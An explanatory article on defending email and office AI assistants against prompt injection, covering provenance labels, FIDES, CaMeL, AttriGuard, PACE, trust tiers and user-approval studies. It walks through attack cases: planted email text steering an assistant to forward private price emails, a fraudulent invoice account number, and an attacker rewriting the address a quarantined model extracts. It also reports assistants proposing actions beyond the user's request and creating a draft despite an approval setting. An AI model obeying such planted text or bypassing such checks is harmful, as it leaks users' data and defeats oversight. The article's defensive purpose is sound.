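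- Integrity labels record whether an attacker could have influenced the data. Trusted (T) comes below untrusted (U), written T ⊑ U.
- Confidentiality labels record who may see the data. Public (L, for low) comes below secret (H, for high), written L ⊑ H.

A value computed from several inputs takes their join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. So T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U. With both kinds of label, a trusted secret combined with an untrusted public web page gives something untrusted and secret:

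(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

Labels can also list the people who may read a text and those who could have written it. Only people who may read every input may read a combined text, and its possible writers are everyone who could have written any of the inputs. If Dana and Ben may read one email, and Dana and Carla may read another, only Dana may read a summary of both.

### One outside email among forty

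Suppose Dana's week of mail consists of forty internal messages, which her firm trusts, and the supplier's. The label of the summary is

T ⊔ T ⊔ … ⊔ T ⊔ U = U.

The proportion of outside emails makes no difference, so one among four thousand would have the same effect. The software has to be this strict because the model mixes all its inputs, and nothing in the output shows which email affected which sentence.

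The taint then spreads to what the assistant does next. If the firm lets the assistant send mail only on the basis of trusted text, the assistant can't send anything after reading the supplier's message, not even a note to Dana's manager about Thursday's meeting. Later requests in the same conversation have the same problem, because the history goes into every new prompt. This is called label creep. Labels only become more restrictive, until nearly everything is untrusted or secret and the assistant can do hardly anything.

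Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary agent, without any remedy for label creep, and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. With no attacks under way, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of tasks in the chat program Slack fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### Keeping labels from spreading

It helps to label smaller units of text, such as the separate fields of an email, so that the arrival time recorded by the server stays trusted while the subject and body do not. Software could also have the model summarise each of the 41 messages in a separate call. Forty summaries would then be trusted and one untrusted, but because each call contains only one message, the model would no longer notice that the supplier's delivery date clashes with a colleague's plan.

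Another remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The software stores the text in a variable, a named slot in its own memory, and gives the model only the name. The model can then issue a command to put the contents of variable 7 into a Slack message without receiving the text itself. When a task requires processing the text, the software gives it to a second model that has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern.

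Sometimes the first model needs to know something about the hidden text before it can decide what to do. The software can let through only an answer of a fixed kind, such as yes or no, a choice from a short list, or a date. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a date within one year carries about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), which is too little to encode a sentence about price emails. The answer can still be false, though, and several answers together carry more information. An attacker who controls twenty yes-or-no answers can choose among about a million combinations.

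A fourth approach is to label an answer based only on the messages that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe earlier research in which software looks for those messages, generates the answer again from them alone, and labels it accordingly. If the supplier's message didn't influence the note about Thursday's meeting, the note would stay trusted.

### FIDES

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines several of these remedies. It attaches an integrity label and a confidentiality label to every message, tool result and tool argument. An ordinary program called the planner keeps the conversation history and controls what the model receives.

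The planner doesn't hide everything. It compares the label of each field in a tool result with the label of the conversation so far, and hides a field only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to check the week's mail for a meeting request and, if there is one, to put the meeting in her calendar:

1. The model calls the mail tool.
2. The planner stores the untrusted subjects and bodies in variables. The model sees their names, along with any trusted fields.
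3. The model has a quarantined model, which has no tools, check the hidden text for a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no, and it goes into a new variable.
4. The model opens that variable and sees "yes".
5. It has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants, which stay hidden.
6. It calls the calendar tool with the name of the variable that holds those details. The software fills in the contents, checks the call and its labels against the firm's policy, and only then runs the tool.

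The supplier's sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search Dana's mail or send anything. The "yes" in step 4 is untrusted too, so the policy has to make an exception for single yes-or-no answers. The model can also open a variable that contains free text, but the conversation then takes on that text's label, and the software may refuse later calls.

#### What it guarantees

The confidentiality guarantee is a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that differ only in their secrets, so that an attacker who sees just the public part can't tell them apart. Let *g* be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

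if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂),

where =ₗ means "looks the same to the attacker". In other words, the calls never copy a secret into a public place.

The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from which calls the assistant makes. If Dana's assistant sends a supplier an order only when a confidential memo approves the budget, the supplier can infer the approval from the order. Preventing such implicit flows would require forbidding almost every public action once the assistant has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Designers of web browsers and Android monitoring tools have accepted the same compromise.

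FIDES also doesn't protect the content of a summary. A planted email can still make the quarantined model return an empty summary or praise a hotel. The result carries an untrusted label, which an interface could display to Dana, but someone would have to design that interface and she would have to notice the label.

#### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers ran their main tests on GPT-4o and repeated some on o1, an early reasoning model. Both models are now old. Without policy checks, they counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

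It was therefore the checks that stopped the attacks. What FIDES adds is that the assistant remains more useful while they are on, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks (GPT-4o) | Ordinary agent, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
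| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

On average, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points higher when both used o1. But it completed far fewer tasks than an agent with no protection. With o1, the average fell from 84% to 61%. Costa and colleagues also report a much smaller loss of 6.3 points, but they measured it with the checks switched off.

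A better model would recover only part of the loss. Some failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names or making unnecessary calls, which a current model would probably do less often. But in 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on what the untrusted data contains, for example when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. FIDES blocks many of these tasks by design. If it completed every other banking task and none of these, it would score 56.2%, the same as its score with o1.

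Two choices in the tests make the results less informative about a real inbox. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be, whereas Dana's firm would have to guess. They also left out the mechanism that forces the quarantined model's answers into a fixed form, so the tests don't show how well the yes-or-no remedy works.

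The third choice was to have the policy for sending money check whether the model had decided to pay in a trusted context, and ignore the labels of the arguments. If Dana asked the assistant to pay the week's invoices, the decision would be trusted because it was hers, and the thief's account number could pass from a hidden variable into the payment. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that requires a trusted recipient. Dana would then need a trusted record of each supplier's account, which her firm ought to have anyway.

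### A criticism of FIDES, checked against its design

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) criticises FIDES and presents its own defence, FlowSeal. It studies outsiders who persuade an agent to reveal private data without any injection. In one attack, the outsider shares a page and asks the agent to fill in its own section. In another, the outsider lists true and false claims about someone and asks the agent to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. Against a defence consisting of a detailed prompt, the first attack leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items and the second 75.6%. FlowSeal reduced these figures to 0.5% and 2.3%.

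In the FIDES algorithm given by Costa and colleagues, the model only proposes a tool call. An ordinary program checks the call against the policy and blocks it if it fails. Shim and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that all policy enforcement in FIDES is "performed by the LLM backend", and to conclude that an outsider who confuses the model can get past it. The model does decide whether to open a hidden variable, but opening one makes the conversation's label more restrictive, so a confused model that opens everything can do less.

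The attacks point to two limits of FIDES. The deletion attack reveals information through the agent's choice of which entries to delete, an implicit flow that explicit secrecy doesn't cover. FIDES also depends on correct labels. One of its policies lets a message go to someone who isn't a permitted reader if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user wanted this. If the software labelled an outsider's request as the user's own, as OpenClaw did with group chats, a confused model could send private data and the check would pass. With correct labels, the outsider's request would be untrusted, and FIDES would probably block both the shared page and the deletions. Nobody has measured this. Shim and colleagues didn't run FIDES because, they explain, it has a different purpose and doesn't fit their test environment.

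Someone or something has to decide when a provenance label no longer matters, and FlowSeal uses a language model for this. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing call, but when tainted data might be going to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text and answers "safe" or "blocked". When Shim and colleagues replaced this model with a rule that always answered "blocked", the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 72.4% to zero, because every recipient in the test counted as unknown and the data's owners ignored all requests for permission. With a rule that always answered "safe", the first attack leaked 24.9% of the items.

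### Working out the source afterwards

Many assistants don't label text with its source, and labels that cover the whole context don't show which email caused a particular action. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the source of an action from the assistant's behaviour.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang et al., 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after the agent has finished. NeuroTaint builds a graph that connects each outside text to the agent's later steps. When the agent saves a note to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source with the note, so the link survives into the next session. If the supplier had planted a false preference in Dana's assistant, an investigator could trace it to its source a month later.

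For each consequential tool call, such as a sent email, NeuroTaint then looks for traces of the outside text:

1. It searches the call for a unique code that it attached to the text when the agent first read it.
2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It compares the meaning of the call with that of the whole text, using embeddings.
4. It repeats the comparison for each part of the text, because a planted sentence can get lost in a long page.
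5. If nothing matches, it shows a language model the history with the outside text replaced by something neutral, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

The last step is for cases where the text changed what the agent did but doesn't appear in the agent's output. For instance, the supplier's sentence could make Dana's assistant forward her price emails, and the forwarded emails would contain none of the supplier's words.

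Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, outside text influenced the final call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.928. FIDES scored 0.522.

The comparison is unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block calls, not explain them. The researchers scored it as a detector that treats a path from an outside source to a consequential call as strong evidence of influence. It also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which may be due more to how the researchers connected it than to the method. On an existing set of injection tests, both systems scored above 0.99.

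NeuroTaint's own score may be too high as well. Its usual threshold for similarity of meaning was 0.60, but Cai and colleagues report a stricter one of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these were the policies for scenarios without any influence, the detector's settings contained a hint about the right answer. NeuroTaint also wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the call merely shared a subject with the outside text. That would be a nuisance in Dana's job, where half the mail is about deliveries. The audit takes place afterwards, so it can't get the price emails back, though it can help an investigator show what an email caused.

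AttriGuard works while the agent is running. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, start from the idea that a legitimate tool call follows from the user's request, while an injected call needs the push of the outside text. For a proposed call *c*, they define the control effect of that text as

log *p*(*c* | original text) − log *p*(*c* | weakened text),

where *p* is the probability that the model makes the call, and the weakened text keeps the facts but has less power to steer the model. Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call still appears when the model reads the weakened version:

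1. The model proposes a call, such as a search for Dana's price emails.
2. A second model rewrites the outside text. It turns code-like structures into plain prose and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The first model receives the same history of actions with the rewritten text, and proposes its next step again.
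4. If an equivalent call appears, the software runs the original one. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. Otherwise the software blocks the call and gives the model a warning.

The agent itself works from the original text. In tests by He and colleagues, it completed 70.6% of tasks this way and 61.8% when it acted on the rewritten version.

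Attack success rates fell to nearly zero on 882 AgentDojo attack cases, with four kinds of fixed attack and four models. In the main comparison, which covered two of the models, no attack succeeded. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3 70B. Runs took about three times as long. In a separate test, a gentler rewriting that removed only code-like structures let 12.2% of attacks through.

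He et al. also tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that knew the defence and could try up to 200 times on each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases (6.6%) on Gemini and six (9.8%) on Llama. The other defences they tested this way failed in 25% to 82% of cases. This is a good result for AttriGuard, but the sample was small, the models are now old, and the researchers state that it offers no proof of robustness.

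They exclude attacks that only change what the assistant writes, and tasks in which the user leaves a decision entirely to outside text, such as a request to finish a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Dana's supplier checklist is close to such a task. The thief's invoice would probably get through too. The rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the model would read the same false account number both times and propose the same payment.

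## Trust tiers: deciding what each source may cause

A provenance label can show that a message came from a supplier, but the software needs a separate policy to set what the message may cause. One way to write that policy is to sort sources into trust tiers, classes of sources that share the same limits on what their content may cause.

A trust tier sets what a source may cause an assistant to do. It has little to do with whether anyone believes the source's content, so the software that applies the tiers never has to work out whether a text is true. For example, Dana may believe a trade newsletter's report that steel prices have risen, but she has no reason to let the newsletter make her assistant send an email. She may also want the assistant to attach a file to a draft even though she doubts her manager's claim that the file is urgent.

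A source must not be able to change its own tier. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an authorised user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and outside content can't expand anyone's permissions. An email that asks the assistant to treat its sender as a colleague therefore doesn't change what that email may cause.

### A policy for Dana's office

This table shows one policy Dana's firm might choose. "Start an action" here means to cause a tool call that Dana's request didn't cover.

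| Source | May the assistant summarise it? | May it supply a value? | May it start an action? | May it choose a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's request, typed to the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company policy | Yes | Yes, including suppliers' bank details | Only actions the firm has set up in advance | It can list permitted and forbidden recipients |
| Colleagues | Yes | Yes, except bank details | Drafts, and anything else Dana has agreed to | Other colleagues |
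| Known outside contacts | Yes | Dates, quantities and the like | Drafts only | Only their own address on file |
| Unknown senders | Yes, marked as unknown | Only if Dana confirms it | No | No |
| Open web | Yes, with a link to the page | Only if Dana confirms it | No | No |

Under this policy, the supplier's planted sentence can't trigger a search for price emails or determine the outside address. The policy also stops the invoice with the thief's account number, because a known contact isn't allowed to supply bank details and the assistant has to use the account in the firm's records.

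The policy also inconveniences honest people. A supplier who asks Dana to copy in a new employee can't supply that person's address, so Dana has to type it herself. Because the assistant is allowed to summarise everything, a stranger's false claim of urgency can still reach her. When the assistant combines several texts, the result takes the lowest tier among them, so the label creep described earlier affects tiers too.

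### Hard cases

Suppose a thief has taken over a colleague's account. The thief's messages pass sender authentication and get the colleague's tier. If Dana lets colleagues have price files on request, the thief can ask for one, and the assistant will send it to the colleague's mailbox, where the thief can read it. The firm should therefore give colleagues only the rights it could tolerate a thief having. It might let them request a meeting note but require Dana's approval for a price file.

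An email with the same sender and recipient address, like the sample from the Barracuda campaign, looks like a note Dana sent to herself. If software gave her address the top tier, anyone who forged it could give the assistant orders. In the table, the top tier covers only what Dana types to the assistant, so even a real note to herself can't start an action from the inbox. She loses the convenience of emailing instructions to the assistant, but retyping them takes little effort.

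An outsider's calendar invitation is easy to misclassify because it is stored in Dana's own calendar. Its tier should depend on who organised the event. The title could then appear in her daily summary but couldn't trigger actions such as opening a window or starting a video call, which event titles did in the attacks on Gemini. The meeting time is harder to contain. If the calendar adds invitations automatically, an assistant looking for a free hour may treat the time the outsider chose as taken.

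Dana's supplier checklist becomes a problem if a guest from another firm can edit it. The cautious rule gives the whole document the guest's tier, so the assistant can't follow the checklist. If the software keeps an edit history, the assistant could use the last version that only employees had edited. Dana could also read and approve the current version, and any later edit would need a new approval.

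The most awkward case is a password-reset email that Dana is waiting for. It may come from an automated address she has never seen, yet she wants the assistant to use the link in it. Her request can justify an exception that lets the assistant take one link from the email and use it only to open the site she named. An attacker could still send a fake reset email at the right moment, so the software should check that the link's domain belongs to that site.

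The reset email also has to stay private. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a message asking an assistant to forward its user's password-reset emails and then delete them. Tiers limit what a text can cause, but not who may receive it, so the firm needs a separate rule for secrets. The simplest rule would be to keep reset emails away from the assistant and have Dana open them herself.

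### Two rules that avoid ranking sources

The cases above take a lot of judgement, and most people won't write a table like this one. A coarser rule depends only on what the assistant can do.

Willison advises people who connect their own tools never to combine all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He distrusts products that promise to detect attacks, because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

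An inbox assistant starts with two of the three, because the mail is private and anyone with Dana's address can write to it. The practical one to remove is the third, a way to send data out. The assistant must not send mail, fetch web addresses it has composed, or display links and outside images that could carry data. It can still search, summarise and save drafts. A planted email might get the assistant to put private data into a draft, but the data would leave only if Dana sent it.

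Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than the external communication in Willison's trifecta because it includes changes that send no data out. Meta's rule therefore excludes an assistant that could delete Dana's mail on instructions from a stranger's email, while the trifecta doesn't, because it only guards against data theft.

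Meta works through the choices for an email assistant, and each has a clear cost for Dana:

| Properties kept | What the assistant may do | What Dana gives up |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Read mail from trusted senders only, and act on it | Help with strangers' mail, including new customers |
| A and C | Read anything and act, but without her mailbox or other private data | Nearly everything she uses it for |
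| A and B | Read all her mail, but send only to trusted recipients or after she has checked the message | Unattended replies to everyone else |

A and B together suit her best, since on Friday she asked only for a summary and drafts. A strict reading of C would also require her to approve filing, deleting and calendar changes. Allowing trusted senders or recipients partly brings back ranking, and a trusted account would stay on either list after being hijacked.

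An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently turns off communication before it opens internal systems. Dana's assistant could research a supplier online, then turn off communication and read her mail. Any text planted on a web page it had read would still be in its context and could distort its summary. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's answers, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if the user confirms a warning without thinking.

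### PACE: checking each call against the request

Both rules would stop Dana's assistant from sending a routine reply unattended, even if she had just asked for exactly that reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, propose a finer rule that compares each tool call with what the user requested. PACE stands for Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement, and the paper dates from October 2026. In Dana's case the method would work roughly like this:

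1. The software turns her request into a capability, a record of what the assistant may do, with which resources, within what budget and for how long. It reads only the channel she types in, so neither an email nor the model's own output can widen the capability.
2. The model proposes a tool call. The software freezes the call and tries to match each argument to a value it has already recorded, in order to find out where the argument came from.
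3. An effect check works out what the call would do and compares that with the capability.
4. A path check looks through a graph of the session's data for a route from private data or outsiders' text to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it looks for the cheapest way to cut it, which often means blocking the call.
5. The software runs, changes or blocks the call, and adds the outcome to the graph.

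Dana's request for a summary and drafts covers reading the week's mail and saving drafts. A call that sends her price emails to an outside address would fail the effect check, however well the supplier disguised the instruction.

The path check alone has the same problem as spreading labels, so the tested version of PACE lets the effect check restore calls that the path check blocked. Li and colleagues prove their strongest guarantees for a stricter version that doesn't restore these calls, but they did not test that version.

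PACE was tested on eight sets of agent tasks with three models: GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. Of 79 comparisons between defences, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. In AgentDojo's worst group of attacks, PACE cut the success rate against GPT-5.6-luna from 100% to 8.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.8% to 72.1%. Its weakest result was on another test, where 30.8% of one group of attacks still succeeded against that model, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

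Li and colleagues also switched the parts on and off, using 1,167 cases and the Qwen model:

| | No defence | Path check only | Effect check only | Full PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 37.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 76.8% | 13.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | 25.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 66.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

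The effect check accounted for most of the benefit. PACE reduced the share of completed tasks more in the table's smaller test set than in the full tests, where the drop never exceeded three percentage points. The smaller set has a different mix of tasks, so the drop in a real office could depend heavily on what its staff ask for.

An automated attacker that adapted to the defence succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an unprotected agent and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%. All 30 attacks aimed at actions outside the user's request, which PACE should be best at stopping. A request to pay the week's invoices names no account, so, as with FIDES, the firm's payment rules would decide whether the agent could pay the thief's account. Li and colleagues wrote policies for each set of tests before the final runs, and Dana's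 firm would have to write its own.

The comparisons with other defences are less reliable than PACE's own figures. On a set of web tasks, attacks succeeded more often against FIDES than against an agent with no defence, for all three models. This is probably because FIDES wasn't suited to that test or to the way the researchers connected it.

### How much user approval is worth

Trust tiers, the Rule of Two and many products leave the difficult decisions to the user, which helps only if the user notices when something is wrong.

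The largest test of whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts suggests that they often miss them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using a programming assistant. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

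Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which is consistent with these figures, though most of those prompts are presumably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

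People did better in an experiment closer to Dana's work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

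Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. A second group judged only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on, and blocked 53.9%. The reviewer passed on all seven excessive actions, so this figure also depends on human decisions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked 39.6% (97 of 245).

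The rules did little because people mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about each action separately. Perhaps people who had written rules felt already protected by them. The comparison is imperfect, because people with rules saw only the prompts that their own rules produced. The excessive actions also came from the assistant itself rather than from planted text, and many looked helpful, so an attacker's request might be easier or harder to spot.

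#### What a prompt needs to show

A person can't make a good decision from an approval prompt that leaves out the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a command that runs a script authorises whatever the script contains.

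If Dana's assistant asked only whether it could use Gmail, she would probably agree, since she had just asked it to work on her mail. If the prompt showed a dozen price emails going to an unfamiliar address, she would have a good chance of stopping it. Software with provenance labels could also show that the address came from the supplier's message. The study of practitioners suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action. Dana can delete a draft but can't recall a sent email, so an assistant that asks only before sending would interrupt her less and leave her more attention for actions she can't undo.

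Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that people read a proposal more carefully when it is about their work.

Even a complete prompt can't help if the user can't tell whether the details are right. Few people know a supplier's account number by heart, so showing Dana the thief's number would achieve little. A program that compares it with the number on file would be much more likely to catch the fraud.

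### What mail assistants document

Companies mostly limit what agents can do by action rather than by source. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, and none let users mark data sources as more or less trusted. The paper argues that trust labels don't match how people think about their data, so they would be hard to use even if they took little effort.

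Anthropic's Claude became able to send Gmail messages in August 2026, as Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before sending, replying or forwarding. In auto mode, it can do all three without asking, unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Users can switch to manual approval and, where the option is available, set a tool to "Always ask".

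This exception became much more important in late October, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox* (Egbon, 2026) had warned readers against letting Claude send mail without their approval. People on those plans may now have to change a setting to follow that advice. Another Anthropic help page still describes the Gmail connector as read-only, so a user who found only that page would badly underestimate what Claude can do.

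Some evidence suggests that the automated check works against planted text. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code in auto mode, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested. But the attacks had been developed against an older model and not redesigned to beat auto mode. The safety company Apollo Research inserted a separate set of synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it.

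ChatGPT may show an approval card before it acts in a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices including refusing, allowing the action once, allowing future low-risk actions and always allowing. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* could read the exact email before approving it, but had to click "Details" first, a step that someone in a hurry could easily skip.

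Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested several assistants in May and June and found that the approval settings didn't always apply. They couldn't set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode used, and the agent could reach Gmail there without the approval that ordinary chat required. Claude created an email draft without asking, although they had set that tool to "Needs approval". Both products have changed since then, so they may now behave differently.

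OpenAI's Lockdown Mode also follows the logic of the trifecta. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents it as an optional protection for people at higher risk. It disables certain tools outright, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) explains, so the model cannot call them. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that limiting outgoing requests removes some useful features.

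When the TechRadar reviewer asked Google's Gemini to send an email, it replied that it couldn't send messages directly. A chatbot's account of its own abilities is weak evidence, but if this one was accurate, an attacker had one fewer way to get data out through Gemini than through ChatGPT. After the calendar attacks, Google said that Gemini asks the user to confirm sensitive actions.

Of the Microsoft 365 Copilot protections described earlier, the reported option to keep outside messages out of its context is the closest to a trust tier. It is very strict, since Copilot then can't even summarise those messages.

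Considus, a small company, has gone further than any of these in limiting what text from outsiders can do. Its *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes software that connects assistants to Proton Mail. In one setting, the assistant can file and draft emails but has no tool for sending them, so nobody can get it to send anything. When sending is on, the software records where each address first appeared. It allows emails to addresses that have appeared in a message header and blocks those that have appeared only in the text or an attachment. The owner can permit other addresses in a settings file that the assistant can't access.

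The software also requires confirmation before sending, but Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because the assistant itself reports that the user has agreed. The address rule would keep the planted sentence in Dana's mail from working if the outside address appeared only in the text. But the supplier could ask for the price emails to go to the address the message came from, and the rule would allow that address.

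## Planning before reading: separation enforced outside the model

Trust tiers and provenance checks take effect after the model has read the supplier's message and proposed a tool call. Before reading the message, an assistant could instead decide which tools to call and in what order from Dana's request alone, so that the supplier's sentence could not add a step.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if all its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. The plan may contain branches, and outside text may affect which branch runs but can't create a new one.

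### A model that plans and a model that reads

FIDES divides the work between a model that chooses the actions and a quarantined model that reads outsiders' text but has no tools. Willison (2023) proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* and called the first model privileged. The design assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any time. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and gives the privileged model only the names of the variables that hold the text.

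Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single mistake lets a stranger's text reach the privileged model. An attacker can still use a summary to trick Dana into pasting private text into a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker while still following its plan.

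### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' remedy is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which they published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted version of Python because current models write Python well.
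2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where a step requires making sense of outside text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches capabilities to the values. These are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also keeps track of which values the program computed from which others.
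4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the inputs against a security policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

(PACE uses "capability" differently, for a record of what the assistant may do.)

In Bob's case, the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. If the policy allows sending only to trusted addresses and this isn't one of them, the user has to approve the message.

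The design also has a privacy benefit. Reading is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the larger planning model then never receives the mail.

### Dana's request as a program

On Friday, Dana asked for a summary of the week's mail and drafts of any replies that were due. A privileged model might turn that into the following program, in which `read` calls the quarantined model:

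```
messages = search_mail(since="Monday")
summary = read("Summarise these messages", messages)

for m in messages:
    if read("Does this need a reply? Yes or no", m) == "yes":
        related = search_mail(subject=m.subject)
        reply = read("Draft a reply, using the related mail", m, related)
        save_draft(to=m.sender, body=reply)

show(summary)
```

Suppose the firm's policy allows any search of Dana's mail, but allows a draft only if its recipient is allowed to read everything used to write it. If the recipient isn't, the interpreter prompts Dana.

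The supplier's planted sentence reaches the quarantined model in the second line. Even if that model follows it completely, it can only return text. The program contains no step that sends mail, and the supplier can't add one, so at worst Dana gets a strange summary.

A cleverer supplier could use the steps already in the program. If the supplier's message has the subject "Prices", the program retrieves Dana's other emails with that subject, and the planted sentence can instruct the quarantined model to copy them into the reply. With the dual-model pattern alone, Dana would find a draft to the supplier containing her price emails, and might send it. CaMeL's interpreter records that the reply came partly from emails the supplier may not read, so it stops and asks her. It would also stop if the reply used nothing from those emails, because it can't detect what the quarantined model did with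 them. This is the label creep that also affects FIDES.

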